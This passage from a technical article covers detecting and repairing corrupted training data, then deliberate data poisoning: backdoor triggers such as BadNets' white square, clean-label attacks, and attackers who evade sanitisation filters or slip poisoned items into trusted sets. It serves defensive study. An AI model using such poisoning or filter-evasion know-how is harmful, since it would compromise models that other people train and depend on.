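With shirts labelled, the detector became much better at finding shirts, pullovers and coats, but it caught only 29% of boots, down from 92%. The average over the nine kinds still rose, from 0.35 to 0.43. Averages such as those for Deep SAD above can therefore improve while the detector loses most of its ability to find one kind of outlier.

Ye and colleagues found that labelling outliers does more harm the more closely they resemble the normal items. Shirts look like tops, so a network that has to tell them apart must change its scoring a great deal, which disturbs the scores of everything else. Labelling sneakers did almost no harm, because they are already easy to separate from tops. This is a problem for data cleaning, since a damaged picture usually looks very similar to a clean one.

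The effect appeared with six kinds of detector and on other data. In recordings of mobile-phone spectrum, labelling one narrow-band attack raised detection of a second narrow-band attack from almost nothing to 93%, but detection of two wide-band attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. Detectors that use an autoencoder still found boots fairly well (0.90, down from 0.98), but their detection of trousers worsened almost as much as that of the other detectors.

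Ruff and colleagues found that detection improved when they drew the same number of labels from more classes. In the last column of the table above, adding labelled sneakers brings boots back to 0.95, but trousers, which resemble neither labelled kind, stay at 0.05. Takahashi and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result. Their labels covered up to eight classes and always left one out. On all eight datasets, both Deep SAD and positive-unlabelled Deep SVDD found the missing class, on average, at least as well as label-free Deep SVDD did. However, on three of the eight, a different label-free detector was better at finding the missing class than positive-unlabelled Deep SVDD. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, an isolation forest scored 0.961 against 0.835.

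If the trusted set lacks one type of outlier, it follows from the identity that a generative model will keep producing that type. Takahashi and colleagues give the example of a model that should generate only even digits, with a trusted set that contains 1, 3, 5 and 7 but no 9. They expect the model to keep generating nines. In their data, nines would make up about 1.8% of the unlabelled pictures. Subtracting the other odd digits removes no nines, and dividing by 1 − β raises their share to 2.0%.

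## Choosing the trusted set, setting the threshold and checking the repairs

Kinds of error that the trusted set lacks tend to remain after cleaning, and labels for other kinds can make a detector worse at finding them. The number of items a person checks and the way they pick them therefore both matter. Clean items from the trusted set that are kept out of training can supply a threshold with a known rate of false alarms. The trusted set is much less useful for checking repairs, because a label doesn't record what an item looked like before the damage.

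### Seeing every kind of error

Suppose that 15% of a dataset is corrupted, split evenly among eight types of damage, as in the clothing experiment at its lowest corruption level. Each type then affects 1.875% of the items. The chance that a random sample of 100 items contains no example of a given type is (1 − 0.01875)^100, or 0.15. On average, such a sample misses 1.2 of the eight types, and only about one sample in four contains them all. In a sample of 400, the chance of missing a given type falls to 0.0005, so almost every sample contains all eight.

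One example of each type may not be enough; the main results for the Clean Subspace VAE (CLSVAE) used ten. Labelling pictures at random would take 533 labels to collect an average of ten per type, and about 450 of them would go to clean pictures. Searching for examples takes less work than random labelling if there is a quick way to find them. In a table, sorting a column by how often each value occurs brings up a recurring 0 or a repeated misspelling. With pictures, someone who has found one watermark can look for similar images, or for others from the same source.

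People can search only for errors they already know about, but a random sample also gives information about unknown ones. If 100 random labels include no errors of some type, that type probably makes up less than 3% of the data (at 95% confidence). In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of labels. For the 54,000 clothing pictures, 3% is about 1,600, more than any of the eight types contributes at 15% corruption. A sample of 100 therefore can't rule out a ninth type as common as any of the other eight.

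A random sample also gives an estimate of the corruption level, which CLSVAE and the positive-unlabelled methods need as a setting. If 15 of 100 random items are corrupted, the true level is probably between 9% and 24%. If 60 of 400 are, the range narrows to about 12% to 19%. Items found by searching don't give this estimate. A sensible plan is to label a random sample first, then search for more examples of the types of corruption it contains.

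Labelling only the items with the highest scores mostly finds errors that the model already detects. For example, if the model has learnt a line as part of the clothing, pictures with the line get low scores and the labeller never sees them.

### Turning scores into p-values

CLSVAE's natural threshold, a 50% probability of corruption, depends on accurate classifier probabilities. These may be quite inaccurate when the trusted set comes from a search and contains a much larger share of corrupted examples than the full dataset.

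Conformal p-values don't depend on accurate probabilities. They compare each item with n clean items that a person has checked and kept out of training, known as references:

p = (1 + number of references with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If one of 19 references scores at least as high as the new item, then p = 2/20 = 0.1. A clean item's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so its p-value is 0.1 or less only 10% of the time. This holds for any score and any model, provided the new item and the references come from the same distribution. A poor model will miss outliers but won't raise the false alarm rate.

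Because of the 1 in the numerator, the smallest possible p-value with ten references is 1/11, or about 0.09, so no item can be significant at the 5% level, however extreme it is. A 1% test needs at least 99 references.

The p-values also come in steps. With 50 references, the largest value that doesn't exceed 0.05 is 2/51, so a 5% test is really a 3.9% test. One remedy is to replace the 1 in the numerator with a random number between 0 and 1. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, tried this in a simulation with 50 references. The share of outliers detected at the 5% level rose from 37% to 42%, compared with 44% for an ideal test that knows the exact distribution of clean scores. With 500 references, the change made almost no difference. But an item near the threshold can pass in one run and fail in the next.

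The random numbers must not depend on the scores. In another of their simulations, where some clean items scored higher than the outliers, giving the smallest random numbers to the most suspicious items raised the expected share of clean items among those flagged from 2.5% to 31%, against a target of 5%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the reference sets that a user might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the true false-alarm rate varies between sets. With 100 references and a 10% threshold, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 91, and it exceeds 15% for about one reference set in 18. With 1,600 references, it is unlikely to exceed 12%. The paper also proposes adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 references, the adjustment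 raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

None of this limits the number of outliers that the detector misses. Estimating that number requires held-out corrupted items of each type, and a few items give only a rough estimate. If a detector flags all ten held-out pictures with a diagonal line, it could still be missing up to 26% of such pictures (at 95% confidence).

### More references for rarer outliers

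A fixed threshold works badly when outliers are rare. Suppose 1% of the 54,000 pictures are damaged. A test that wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures will flag about 535 of them. Even if it also catches all 540 damaged pictures, about half of the pictures it flags are clean.

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean items among those flagged. For a limit of 10% and m items, we sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.1 × k/m, and flag the k items with the smallest p-values. The usual proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same references. Bates and colleagues proved that the rule still keeps the false discovery rate within the limit, again on average over reference sets.

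To see how many references this takes, suppose the detector is perfect and every outlier gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). If a share c of the items are outliers, they fill the first c × m places in the ranking, and the rule flags them when

1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.1 × c

| Corruption level | References needed |
|---|---|
| 45% | 22 |
| 35% | 28 |
| 15% | 66 |
| 5% | 199 |
| 1% | 999 |

The number of references needed depends on the share of items that are outliers, not on the total number of items. Slightly fewer references can be enough, because some clean items also outscore every reference and count towards k. Heavy corruption makes training harder, but it reduces the labelling needed to set a threshold. At 35% corruption, labelling about 43 random items yields the 28 clean ones needed, while at 1% someone has to check about 1,000.

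These are minimum figures. With 28 references, on average about 1 in 29 of the 35,100 clean clothing pictures would outscore them all, which is 1,210 pictures, or 6% of those flagged. But for about one reference set in 19, more than a tenth of the clean pictures would outscore every reference, and at least 16% of the flagged pictures would be clean. Bates and colleagues' adjustment makes the limit hold for 90% of reference sets, but raises the number of references needed from 28 to about 130.

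Real detectors also miss some outliers. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) derives a rule of thumb that uses k, the number of outliers an ideal test could detect, instead of the total number. If only half the outliers at 35% corruption are detectable, the requirement doubles to 57.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) show in *Beyond Validity* how abruptly detection can fail. With 1,000 references, 1,000 items to test and a 10% limit, the rule needs ten items at the smallest possible p-value before it can flag any of them. A perfect detector finds every outlier if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if it contains five, because it then depends on clean items reaching that value by chance. They also found that detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of outliers they find this way, because AUROC averages over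 all thresholds while the rule uses only the extreme end of the ranking.

### Keeping the references out of training

References are useful only if the model treats them exactly like the items under test. If the classifier is also trained on these clean pictures, it learns to give them low scores. This effect could be strong in CLSVAE, which gives its few labels a very large weight in training. Suppose none of the 100 clean training pictures scores above 0.02, while a typical new clean picture scores 0.1. The new picture then gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/101, and the user would flag most of the clean data. Using the references to choose a model's settings, as the CLSVAE study did with its trusted set, causes a milder form of the same bias.

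Setting the references aside completely isn't quite right either. A model for data cleaning trains on the unlabelled items that it later scores, so it may fit them slightly better than references it has never used. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, solve this with a method called AdaDetect:

1. Split the clean items into two groups, and keep the labels of only one group.
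2. Mix the other group, which will serve as references, into the unlabelled data.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the labelled clean items from the mixture, and use its output as the score.
4. Compute p-values from the hidden references and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule.

They proved that this keeps the false discovery rate within the limit however bad the classifier is, provided that its scores don't depend on the order of the items in the mixture. The same method should work for CLSVAE. With 100 items labelled clean and 35% corruption, a user could hide 28 of them in the unlabelled data and train on the other 72.

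When even that is impractical, the same clean items can be used for both training and calibration. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) describes methods that train several models, each with part of the clean data left out, and score every clean item with a model that didn't train on it. Training ten CLSVAE models would take about seven hours, compared with 40 minutes for one. The guarantee is also weaker, since Marandon and colleagues point out that p-values of this kind may not satisfy the conditions for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule.

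### When the references contain outliers

Someone who needs 1,000 references may be tempted to use 1,000 unchecked items, on the grounds that nearly all of them are clean. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what happens then. Let the references include n₀ clean items and n₁ outliers, and let F be the expected share of those outliers that score no higher than the threshold. For a test at level α, they proved that

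false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

If the outliers tend to score higher than clean items, F is less than 1 − α and the false-alarm rate stays below α. But the test misses more outliers, because a new outlier has to outscore the outliers in the reference set as well as the clean items, which raises its p-value. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports the same effect in particle physics when up to 10% of the references are contaminated.

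If outliers in the reference set score lower than clean items, the error control can fail. This can easily happen with systematic errors, because a VAE that has learnt a line may reconstruct pictures with the line slightly better than clean ones. Suppose 35 of 100 references contain the line and score below all the clean items. If six clean references score higher than a clean picture, its p-value should be 7/66, or 0.106, but the formula gives 7/101, or 0.069. The false-alarm rate can then be up to 1.53 times the intended level.

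Bashari and colleagues tested a way to recover the lost detections with 50 labels. A person checks the 50 highest-scoring references and removes only the outliers. The researchers compared this with removing as many of the highest-scoring references as there were outliers, without checking them. The clean items were CIFAR-10 photographs, the outliers came from six other image collections, and there were 3,000 references. The table gives averages for a test at the 1% level. The detection columns show the number of outliers found relative to the number found with the contaminated references left unchanged.

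| Outliers among references | False alarms, no cleaning | False alarms, top scores removed unchecked | Detection, 50 top scores checked | Detection, all outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 1.79 | 1.96 |

Fifty labels recovered all of the lost detections when 1% of the references were outliers, and about four fifths when 5% were. At 5%, the references include 150 outliers, so 50 labels can remove at most a third of them. The false-alarm rate stayed at or below 1% throughout. But detection rates started low, and with texture photographs as the outliers and 5% contamination, the rate rose only from 12% to 21%.

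Removing suspicious references without checking them also removes clean items with unusually high scores, so the threshold is too low. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) analyses a related problem and finds that such filtering helps only if it removes a larger share of the outliers than of the clean items, and if the clean items it removes have typical scores. Filtering by the score itself violates the second condition.

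The researchers also tried labelling 50 random references and keeping only the clean ones. This detected no outliers at the 1% level, because the p-value can't fall below 0.0196 with 50 references.

The result would be different in most of the datasets discussed so far, where between 15% and 45% of the items are corrupted. Suppose 350 of 1,000 unchecked references are outliers that score above every clean item. At the 10% level, the test flags a new item only if at most 99 references score above it, so it would find only about 28% of the outliers, and 50 labels would barely help. But at 35% corruption the Benjamini–Hochberg rule needs only 28 references, few enough for a person to check them all. Labelling suspicious references is useful mainly when outliers are rare and the reference set has to be large. To decide whether an unchecked batch is clean enough to use, *Conformal Data Contamination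 Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) proposes a test of whether the share of outliers in the batch exceeds a chosen limit.

### Checking repairs without the originals

A person can tell whether a repaired picture looks undamaged, but not whether it matches the original. If a black square hides a shirt's pocket, a repair that fills the square with plain cloth still looks like a good shirt. A detector would pass it too, because the repair comes from a model of clean shirts. Better models can make such mistakes harder to notice. A VAE's blurred patch might make a viewer suspect that something is missing, while a diffusion model fills the gap with sharp, convincing cloth.

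Drawing several repairs can show that a repaired value is uncertain. Eduardo chose VAEs partly because they can produce sampled repairs as well as single reconstructions. With CLSVAE, a user can sample several clean codes from the encoder's distribution and decode each one. With a diffusion model, the user can run the random denoising process several times. Suppose half the shirts that match the visible part of the picture have a pocket, so a certain pixel is 0.2, and the other half have none, so it is 0.8. The repair with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, which is wrong for every shirt. Ten accurate samples would include both values in all but about one case in 500, and the user could then mark the pixel as unknown.

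Agreement among the samples is only weak evidence that the repair is right. A VAE's encoder outputs a normal distribution, which has a single peak, so it may represent only one of two distinct possibilities. A model trained on few shirts with pockets may never draw a pocket. If the model has stored the line in its clean code, every sample will contain the line, so the samples will agree.

Testing repairs properly requires some known correct values. These are easy to get for systematic errors, because the same damage recurs. We can copy a line from a damaged picture onto clean pictures that the model didn't train on, repair them and measure the errors. In a table, we can overwrite a known value with the recurring error and compare the model's repair with the original.

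The measured errors can also give a guarantee for new repairs, using the standard conformal method that Wang's analysis starts from. We sort the errors of n test pictures from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 19 pictures, that is the 18th smallest. If that error is 0.12, the repair of a new damaged picture has at least a 90% chance of an error no larger than 0.12, again on average over possible test sets. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine test pictures.

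This test assumes that the copied damage falls on the same sorts of picture as the real damage. If the camera with the dead row of pixels photographs mostly rare products, copying the dead row onto randomly chosen clean pictures tests the model mainly on common products, and the result will look too good. The test also requires damage that we can reproduce.

Checking repairs against an outside source avoids both problems but takes more work. Someone could photograph 20 of the damaged products again, or look up 20 repaired values in paper records. Even if all 20 repairs are right, up to 14% of all repairs could still be wrong (at 95% confidence).

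### Judging repairs by a later task

People who need the cleaned data for a particular task can compare their results on that task using the original data, the data with flagged items removed, and the data with flagged items repaired. Eduardo cites studies from 2016 and 2021 in which repairing data improved the models later trained on it.

The comparison needs a more reliable measure of success than how much the results change. Muñoz and colleagues planted anomalies in synthetic records of travel choices, and their VAE found 48% of them, compared with 20% for checking one variable at a time. They then removed the 1% to 10% of records flagged as most anomalous from two real datasets. Estimates of how much people would pay to save travel time changed by up to 10% in a survey of hypothetical choices and by up to 54% in records of actual trips. Nobody knows the true values, so the new estimates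 may be better or worse.

We can train a picture classifier on each version of the data and compare its accuracy on held-out clean items. This comparison is imprecise when the trusted set is small. With 100 test items and an accuracy of about 85%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a difference of three points between removal and repair.

Good results on one task also don't show that the individual repairs are right. A classifier can separate shirts from shoes just as well if the repairs have removed every pocket, but a shop counting shirts with pockets would get the wrong number.

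Repairs that are right on average can also distort a statistical analysis. If a model replaces 35% of the values in a column with the column's average, the standard deviation falls by about a fifth. Repairs drawn at random from an accurate model preserve the spread. The analyst can repeat the analysis on several sets of sampled repairs, as statisticians do for missing values in multiple imputation. If the estimates differ widely between sets, the conclusion depends on which repairs were sampled.

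## When the corruption is deliberate

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Unlike accidental corruption, such as a dead row of camera pixels, an attacker can adapt it to escape detection. Developers often collect data from the web or buy it from vendors, so an attacker may need only a user account to contribute to it.

Some attacks only lower a model's accuracy. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger. In BadNets, an early example from 2017, the attacker stamps a small white square in the corner of some training pictures and labels them all as, for example, aeroplanes. A classifier trained on this data recognises a bird, but calls the same bird an aeroplane when the picture contains the square. Defenders measure accuracy on clean pictures and attack success,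 which is the share of pictures with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes data sanitisation as inspecting the training examples and filtering or repairing the suspicious ones.

### Where a trigger resembles a systematic error

The white square closely resembles the squares on the clothing pictures. It alters the same pixels in the same way each time, so the Clean Subspace VAE (CLSVAE) could in principle learn it from a few labelled examples and leave it out of the repair. But Eduardo and colleagues' image tests included no backdoors, and a repair would also have to correct the false label. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) proposes a defence that also relies on this repetition, extracting the recurring pattern from the training set and removing the pictures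 that contain it.

The label-free methods that give less weight to badly predicted values will probably do harm here. A classifier learns the link between a square and a label sooner than it learns what a bird looks like, so most backdoored pictures have unusually low loss early in training. Anti-backdoor learning (2021) therefore isolates the pictures with the lowest early loss and later makes the model unlearn them. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DataElixir*, tested this method against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. It lowered average attack success from 97% to 12%, but accuracy also fell from 93% to 87%, and one attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

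That attack slightly warps each picture instead of stamping a pattern on it. Other attacks compute a different trigger for each picture, so there is no common patch to extract. The changes can also be very faint. Many attacks limit them to 8/255 per pixel, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than the typical reconstruction error of 0.05 in the earlier VAE example. In a clean-label attack, the pictures also keep their correct labels.

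A trigger can consist of normal content. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes a test of an existing defence on the video game Breakout, in which a player knocks tiles out of a wall. The defence neutralised a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen, but failed against one that was a missing tile. CLSVAE assumes that an error adds something to a clean item, but a missing tile adds nothing that doesn't also appear in normal play.

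Poisoned items can be rare, too. If they make up 0.05% of a dataset, a random sample of 180 items has a 91% chance of containing none.

### Purifying the training data with a generative model

Because a defender can't count on finding the poisoned pictures, some methods pass every training picture through a generative model, which should keep the content and remove the trigger. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries two kinds of model. One is a diffusion model that adds a little noise to each picture and removes it again. The other is an energy-based model, a network that gives each picture a number called its energy, which is low for natural pictures. Purification with this model moves the picture towards lower energy in 150 small steps, with some random noise at each step.

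To purify CIFAR-10, they trained both models on 70,000 pictures from ImageNet, so they needed no clean part of the poisoned dataset. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) trains its purifier on the poisoned dataset itself. The purifier encodes the picture as 64 vectors and replaces each with the nearest of 512 learned vectors. The reasoning resembles Eduardo's compression hypothesis, since such a code should have room for the picture but not for a hidden signal as well. A second network, which learns to tell real pictures from reconstructions, keeps the output sharp.

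The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, with 1% of the training images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8/255.

| Defence | Training data for the purifier | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.0% | 94.9% |
| JPEG compression | none needed | 1.8% | 92.9% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 70,000 ImageNet pictures | 1.4% | 92.9% |
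| PureGen, diffusion | 70,000 ImageNet pictures | 1.6% | 91.0% |
| PureVQ-GAN | the poisoned dataset | 1.6% | 94.6% |

On this test, saving the pictures as JPEG files protects the classifier almost as well as any generative model, but the generative models do better than JPEG on harder data. On CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes, the attack succeeded 62% of the time without a defence, 19% with JPEG, 8% with the energy-based model and 5% with the diffusion model. The defences cut accuracy from 86% to between 79% and 82%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the diffusion model stopped a different attack completely but cut accuracy from 65% to 51%. The energy-based model let 2% of the attacks through but cut accuracy by only two points.

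PureVQ-GAN's result is the best in the table, but it needs confirmation. Branch and colleagues describe its reconstructions as nearly lossless, although 64 choices among 512 vectors carry only 576 bits, compared with 24,576 for an uncompressed CIFAR-10 picture. They tested only CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, and they attribute part of the method's robustness to the unpoisoned 99%.

Purification works less well against stronger attacks. When Bhat and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, which is a whole class, the attack succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, 52% with the energy-based model and 6% with the diffusion model. When they also raised the limit on pixel changes to 16/255, it succeeded 78% of the time with the energy-based model, 69% with the diffusion model and 54% with the best combination of the two.

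### Repairing the label as well

DataElixir also tries to find the poisoned pictures and correct their labels. Zhou and colleagues first train a classifier on the poisoned data. They then add noise to every picture and remove it with a diffusion model, doing this five times, and use the classifier to label the versions produced along the way. For example, the classifier labels a bird with a white square as an aeroplane at first, then as a bird once the square is gone. Zhou and colleagues treat such a change of label as a sign of poisoning, replace the picture with one of its purified versions and give it a new label.

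With 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned, the average success rate of the eight attacks fell from 97.4% to 1.5%, and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%. The method found 98% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the clean ones.

It used no labelled clean examples, but the diffusion model had been trained on CIFAR-10, which includes the clean originals of the poisoned pictures. Bhat and colleagues call this a "cheating" baseline when they try it with their own method. Zhou and colleagues also found that diffusion models trained on other data can purify the pictures, with some loss of accuracy. Against five of the attacks, a model trained on ImageNet kept attack success below 1% and accuracy between 92.5% and 93.1%. A model trained on faces kept attack success below 1.4%, but accuracy fell to between 89% and 91%.

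Choosing a source is still risky. When Zhou and colleagues trained the diffusion model on data that contained the same white-square trigger, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time after purification. The model had presumably learned the square as content, just as the VAE had learned the white line. It still removed four other triggers, so the researchers suggest training on data from several unrelated sources.

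Bhat and colleagues found less harm from poisoned training data. When every class in the purifier's training data contained the faint Narcissus patterns, attack success stayed below 2% for both models against attacks that changed pixels by at most 8/255. Against changes of up to 16/255, it stayed below 5% for the diffusion model, about the same as with clean training data. For the energy-based model, it rose from 9% to 18% when the purifier's training data contained patterns of that strength. The harm was plausibly smaller because a little noise hides a faint pattern, whereas a white square stays visible under much more noise.

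Later methods also try to do without a trusted set. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that handle both pictures and text, and requires no clean reference data. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) purify pictures once a model is in use. They blur each picture to destroy the trigger, then restore it with a text-to-image model, guided by tags such as "church" and "clock" that another model extracts from the original. They need no clean samples from the user, but they assume that nobody has tampered with the tagging model.

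*ECLIPSE* (2024) instead enlarges a very small set of clean images and trains a diffusion model on the result. It targets poisons that lower overall accuracy. Because Gaussian noise removes some poisons more easily than others, the method adds a separate step to remove what remains.

### A few bad items in the trusted set

Many defences rely on a trusted set, and an attacker may be able to get items into it. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects five defences, each with a set of 100 or 1,000 supposedly clean pictures.

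| Defence | Measure | Trusted set clean | Trusted set contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which finds poisoned pictures | share found | 99.95% | 3% (1 bad item in 100) |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors from a trained model | attack success | 13% | 82% (8 in 1,000) |
| Neural Cleanse, which does the same | attack success | 19% | 63% (30 in 1,000) |
| MNTD, which recognises backdoored models | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 (10 in 1,000) |
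| MW-Net, which trains on data with wrong labels | accuracy | 91% | 82% (20 in 100) |

If 1% of the pictures in the trusted set are bad, the first defence finds fewer poisoned pictures than guessing, which would find half. MW-Net is far less sensitive. Even with a fifth of the trusted set mislabelled, it is more accurate than training without a defence, which reaches 70%.

People can't reliably keep the set clean either. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies to check 1,000 pictures each, of which 100 were poisoned. The checkers missed about 11% of the poisoned pictures when the attack had changed both picture and label, and more than 86% when it had changed only the picture. They also rejected 9% of the clean pictures. A trusted set made from the pictures they accepted would be about 1.3% poisoned in the first case, which is more than it took to defeat I-BAU,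 and about 9.5% poisoned in the second, hardly better than the 10% in the unchecked data.

Choosing the least suspicious pictures automatically worked no better. Zeng and colleagues tried five outlier scores. When a third of one class carried the white-square trigger, a random choice from that class would be 67% clean, and the pictures chosen using the five scores were between 62% and 76% clean. Against Narcissus, the pictures chosen from the attacked class using one of the scores were all poisoned.

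META-SIFT looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part predicts the other part badly. If most of the data is clean, the clean pictures should end up in the training part and the poisoned ones in the other. Trying every split is impossible, so a small network learns to give each picture a weight. The method trains five copies of this network and averages the weights they give to randomly altered versions of the data.

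Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, none of the 1,000 pictures with the highest weights was poisoned. The selection took about eight minutes, and I-BAU worked as well with the selected set as with a truly clean one in a test on traffic signs. For attacks on a single class, though, only 100 of the 1,000 pictures came from the class that contained poisoned items, so a small failure rate could have gone undetected. The method also assumes that poisoned pictures are a minority in every class, and its precision falls when it selects more than about 5% of the dataset.

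Taking the trusted set from outside the dataset avoids the attacker's tampering but can reduce the model's accuracy. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences that remove backdoors from trained classifiers, using different kinds of clean set, each 5% of the size of the training data. Clean pictures from the original training set preserved accuracy best. Synthetic pictures, pictures from another collection and pictures with altered brightness all reduced it substantially, although unfamiliar pictures sometimes removed the backdoor more thoroughly.

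### Attackers who know the filter

Most of these tests use attacks designed without the defence in mind. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who know the filter. They tested five common filters, including ones that discard training points far from their class average, far from their nearest neighbours, or badly fitted by the model. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of every class.

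Attackers who added 3% poisoned data got past all five filters. The error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, which did not account for the filters, failed. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit faults that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate the poisoned points so that each one looks normal.

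The attackers knew a lot, including the clean training data and the test set, and the models were linear classifiers. Two other datasets, of digits and animal pictures, were harder to attack. But a defender can't assume that an attacker knows less, so the result gives good reason to doubt any filter tested only against older attacks.

Some later researchers have attacked their own defences. Zeng and colleagues used full knowledge of META-SIFT to disguise poisoned pictures in two ways, but the 1,000 pictures it selected were still clean. Zhou and colleagues tried to exploit any trace of a trigger that DataElixir leaves behind, and the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. But designers may not attack their own methods as hard as others would. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested DataElixir against a newer backdoor on three datasets. DataElixir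 reduced the attack's success rate only from 98% to 78%, from 72% to 51% and from 98% to 82%. The attack's correct labels alone don't explain this, because DataElixir had reduced the success rate of an older clean-label attack from 99% to 2%.

### Guarantees that assume accidents

A low level of accidental corruption usually does little harm. If cleaning finds 98% of the outliers in a dataset that was 10% corrupted, about 0.2% of the remaining items are corrupted, which most projects could ignore. But Zeng and colleagues cite a backdoor that works with only 0.05% of Tiny ImageNet poisoned. Ruling out that level of poisoning would take a random sample of about 6,000 labelled items with none poisoned, and the labeller would have to be able to recognise a poisoned item.

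Estimates of how many outliers a detector misses don't carry over to deliberate corruption either. They come from held-out examples of known errors, which the next attack may not resemble. Positive-unlabelled learning has the same problem because it assumes that the labelled outliers are typical of the hidden ones.

Conformal p-values still limit false alarms, but they never limited missed outliers, which are all an attacker needs. Earlier, 999 clean references were just enough to flag outliers that make up 1% of the data, at a false discovery limit of 10%. Suppose one of the 999 is a poisoned item that scores higher than everything else. Every outlier then has a p-value of at least 0.002, and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule would need 2% of all items to have p-values that low before it flagged any. Only about 1.1% do, so it flags nothing. A single poisoned item therefore prevents every detection,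 whereas accidental contamination of the references usually prevents only some.

References from a source that the attacker can't reach would prevent this. But the limit on false alarms holds only if the references come from the same distribution as the clean data, and Wei and colleagues found that even a change in brightness alters how classifiers respond to pictures.
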